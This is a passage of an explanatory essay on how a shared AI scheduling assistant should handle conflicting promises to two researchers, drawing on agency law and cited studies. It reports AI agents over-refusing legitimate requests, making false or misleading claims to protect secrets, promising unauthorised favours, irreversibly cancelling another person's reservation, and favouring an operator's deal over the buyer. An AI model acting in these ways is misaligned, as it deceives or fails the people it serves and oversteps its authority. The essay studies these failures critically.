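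Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models contradictory instructions about matters such as where to save a file. Of the replies that followed one of the two instructions, at most 2.92% flagged the conflict or hedged. The true rate of disclosure is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers identified these replies by keywords and the figure excludes cases where a model asked instead of choosing. When the models chose between two instructions in the same message, they followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. If the laboratory's software combines Ana's and Ben's requests into one message, the agent could pass over Ben's because it came second, and Ben might never learn that there had been a choice.

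The laboratory therefore shouldn't rely on the model to report the conflict. Its booking system can calculate that six hours of promised work won't fit into three and a half, then send both researchers a notice and block any contested run until the notice has gone out. This prevents most false alarms and most cases where the researchers aren't told of a conflict.

### What the law asks of someone who serves two clients

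Human agents have long had to tell their clients about conflicts. In American agency law, an agent owes undivided loyalty to the person they act for, called the principal. The agent must also keep the principal informed of important facts and protect confidential information. Cheong and colleagues take these duties from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that courts widely consult. An agent who serves several principals needs *informed consent* from all of them, meaning that each agrees after learning about the conflict and its likely consequences.

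American lawyers work under similar rules. A lawyer whose clients' interests conflict generally needs informed consent from each. Consent isn't always enough, since one lawyer can't represent both sides of the same lawsuit. If a serious conflict appears after the work has begun, the lawyer may have to withdraw.

Informed consent applies well to the shared machine. Ana and Ben know they share an assistant, but they haven't necessarily agreed to lose a promised afternoon to a coin toss. They can be asked to agree to this on the booking page in the morning, when either can still say no. By 13:30 refusing would leave Ben no better off, so his consent to the draw would mean much less.

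Withdrawal works less well for the assistant than for a lawyer, because a lawyer's client can usually hire another lawyer, but there is only one machine. If the assistant withdrew from both jobs at 13:30 and nobody took over, it would break both promises. If it withdrew only from Ben's job, it would in effect be choosing Ana's.

*Loyalty* needs some adjustment, because the assistant can't put Ana's interests above everyone else's and do the same for Ben. It can still keep outside interests out of the decision. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it for $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the second seller. The price is within the buyer's $500 limit, and the buyer never learns of the cheaper offer. The assistant would be disloyal in the same way if it ran Ana's analysis because her work used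 a paid product from the assistant's developer. Both researchers can reasonably demand that it have no such motive, even though it can't give both of them the machine.

The law also restricts how an agent uses what it knows. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who uses information from one client to benefit another, which breaches the duty of loyalty even if the first client suffers no harm. An assistant that compares deadlines and losses before it declares a tie could face the same problem. If Ana mentioned in a private message that she could probably get an extension, and the assistant counted that in the comparison, it would be using what she told it in confidence to help Ben. The booking page should therefore explain which information the assistant will compare, so that each researcher can decide what to tell it.

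"Disclosure" has a second meaning in agency law, which Riedl and Desai emphasise. An agent dealing with an outsider should reveal whom it represents, so that the outsider knows who will honour the agreement. If the assistant tried to rent a machine for Ben, the rental company would need to know that the laboratory was the customer, but not that the assistant had broken a promise to Ben.

None of this makes the assistant a legal agent with duties of its own. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents can't meet the law's demands, partly because several companies shape their behaviour and partly because an agent's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. Genasci Smith and colleagues would place a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, since software has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages. They think this would need new legislation,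 and propose starting with consumer services in fields such as health and finance. A laboratory's scheduling assistant probably wouldn't be covered, but the laboratory can adopt the same standards voluntarily.

### Keeping one person's confidence while informing another

The assistant owes Ben an explanation but must also respect Ana's privacy. Most research on loyalty in agents that deal with several people covers a different case, where the agent represents one person against another. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as selling a used car for an owner who wanted her lowest acceptable price kept secret. A model could fail by revealing the price, giving in to a pushy buyer, or refusing the owner's legitimate requests.

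Nine models failed in at most about a fifth of cases. Three failed in more than half, almost always by refusing legitimate requests, which they did in 67% of conversations. They leaked secrets in 3%, while the better group refused legitimate requests in 14% and leaked secrets in 12%. Li and Shi tried a detailed prompt and several kinds of training, but every change that reduced one kind of failure increased the other.

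The laboratory should decide in advance what Ana and Ben may each know, because the assistant has obligations to both and should not treat Ben as Ana's opponent. A model trained to guard one person's secrets might wrongly refuse to tell Ben why his analysis is late, and one trained only to be helpful might wrongly tell him that Ana needs hers for a job application.

| What Ben needs to know | What the assistant can tell him | What can stay private |
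|---|---|---|
| Whether to make other plans | His analysis will miss 17:00 and could finish at 19:50 | Everything about Ana |
| Why somebody had to lose | The outage left time for one of two promised jobs | What the other job is for |
| Why he lost | The claims were equal and the coin favoured the other one | Ana's deadline and what she stood to lose |
| Whether the process was fair | The rule, the time of the draw and where to complain | Ana's name, if the record uses job numbers |

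A true tie settled by a coin toss is unusually easy to explain to Ben, because the reason reveals nothing about Ana. If she had won because of a medical emergency, an honest reason would have revealed something about her health. When a choice does depend on private facts, the assistant could tell Ben that the other job ranked higher under the laboratory's rule for urgency, and let the head of the laboratory check the details for him.

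Leaving out a name doesn't always protect the person. If only two people use the machine, Ben will know that Ana won even if the agent doesn't name her, although her reasons can still stay private. Taraz and colleagues found that agents in their simulated company often overlooked such inferences. Before posting in a shared channel, an agent would check that its message didn't name the colleague its employee wanted to avoid. It would then write that the *pairing* on a task was the problem, so everyone in the channel knew whom the employee meant.

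Rules about secrecy can also encourage lying. The agents in that company had to keep the reason private while another agent pressed them to explain. Of the 135 that tried to keep their employee away from the colleague, 41 made false claims, for example that she was especially well prepared for the other task. Another 66 offered a true but misleading reason. The other 28 did neither, and most of those declined to explain. Taraz and colleagues varied the confidentiality instructions in the seven open models. Without any instruction, 71% of agents revealed the secret, compared with 29% under the standard instruction and 1% under a strict one. But the share that avoided deception fell from 38% without an instruction to about 20% with either instruction.

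Adding an order never to lie didn't reduce the number of false claims. All these results come from one scenario, designed to put pressure on the assistant to give a reason. They still suggest a simple precaution of giving the assistant an honest way to keep a secret. It should be free to tell Ben, "I can't share details of the other job," and nobody should press it for a better reason.

### Whether disclosure invites pressure

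Once Ben knows he has lost, he may try to change the result. He could write to Ana, who might give way because he is persistent, or he could keep messaging the assistant about how important his work is. Repeated questions about the other job are also a risk, because Yang and colleagues found in their tests of office assistants that protection of private information generally weakened as conversations went on.

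Telling Ben only at 17:00 would prevent this pressure, but he would lose the chance to find another machine or ask for an extension. The assistant can tell him earlier and still limit the pressure. The message at 13:31 already gives both researchers a private opportunity to give way, so nobody needs to ask Ana again. After the draw, the assistant should reopen the decision only for an error in the record or a fact that would have changed whether the claims were equal. Ben can contest the result on those grounds without having to argue that he deserves the machine more than Ana does.

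Telling Ana also has a drawback. If she learns that Ben went without, she may feel obliged to make up for it, although she did nothing wrong. She needs to know that her run has started, but not what his analysis was for.

### Why an honest notice cannot replace a fair choice

Suppose the assistant always serves whoever comes first in the alphabet and sends the loser a polite, accurate message. It hides nothing from Ben, but he still loses every tie to Ana. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue similarly that when companies disclose conflicts of interest, the disclosure helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it and somewhere else to go. Ben has nine minutes after the draw and perhaps no other machine to use.

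A notice about one decision also can't show a pattern. After four messages, Ben knows that he has lost four times, but not how often Ana has lost to somebody else. The laboratory could publish yearly totals for each rule and each position in the input, without saying who needed what. With only two researchers, the totals would reveal each person's record, but the researchers would already know it from their own messages.

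A good explanation can make a poor decision easier to accept. A courteous message might discourage Ben from checking whether the coin was fair. This is a reason to attach the record of the draw and to have someone other than the assistant answer complaints about it.

### What repair the assistant can offer

Practical help is the easiest way to make amends. At 13:51, the assistant can send Ben's files to another machine, draft his request for an extension or reserve the next free run. None of these keeps the original promise, and a later run won't help him if his results are worthless after 17:00. The assistant should ask him which offer would be useful, because it may not know what he needed the analysis for.

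Every offer is a new promise, so the assistant has to check that it can keep that promise. The machine becomes free at 16:50, but if Chloe has booked it from 17:00, giving Ben the evening would only move his loss to her. Taraz and colleagues describe an August 2026 case in which a user asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent moved him up by cancelling another member's reservation, and then couldn't undo the cancellation.

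The assistant may also offer things that belong to someone else. In the simulated company, 31 of 180 agents promised an unauthorised favour on their employee's behalf, such as reviewing a colleague's work. One agent promised access to meetings that its employee didn't attend. The favours rarely changed the outcome. In the laboratory, the assistant shouldn't tell Ben that Ana will help him with his slides, or that he will win the next tie, unless Ana or the laboratory's rules have already allowed it.

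Spending money raises the same question of authority. Riedl and Desai describe a human agent with permission to spend $100 on a delivery who spends $150. If the agent had no authority to spend the extra $50, the agent has to pay it. An AI assistant has no money to repay, so the laboratory has to set a spending limit that the payment software enforces. Permission to spend a modest amount might even prevent the loss, since an assistant that may spend £100 on rented computing can keep both promises if it finds a suitable machine before 14:00.

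### What falls to the operator

The laboratory gave the assistant authority to make promises, so the laboratory should answer to Ben when one isn't kept. It can pay for computing time, ask a funder to accept late results, or apologise on behalf of people who could have planned better. The assistant can pass on Ben's complaint, but it shouldn't decide whether its own procedure was fair.

If the assistant caused the loss through a fault, the laboratory may have its own complaint against whoever built or supplied it. Cheong and colleagues explain why such complaints are hard to prove. One company may have trained the model, another may host it, and a third may have written the software around it. Without records, an outsider can't tell careless testing from a deliberate trade-off. They suggest the law could sometimes require the company that controls the evidence to show it wasn't at fault.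 The laboratory can help its case by recording when the assistant accepted each job, when it noticed the conflict and when it told Ben.

A lawsuit would rarely be worthwhile for a loss like Ben's. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that people often can't see when an agent has worked against them, and that each person's loss is usually small. They want companies to report serious incidents with consumer agents to the US Federal Trade Commission, including unauthorised actions, financial damage and harmful departures from a user's instructions. Ben's loss in a fair draw wouldn't belong in such a report, but a developer who discovered that its assistant had faked the draw in a thousand laboratories should report it and tell the thousand people who lost out as Ben did.
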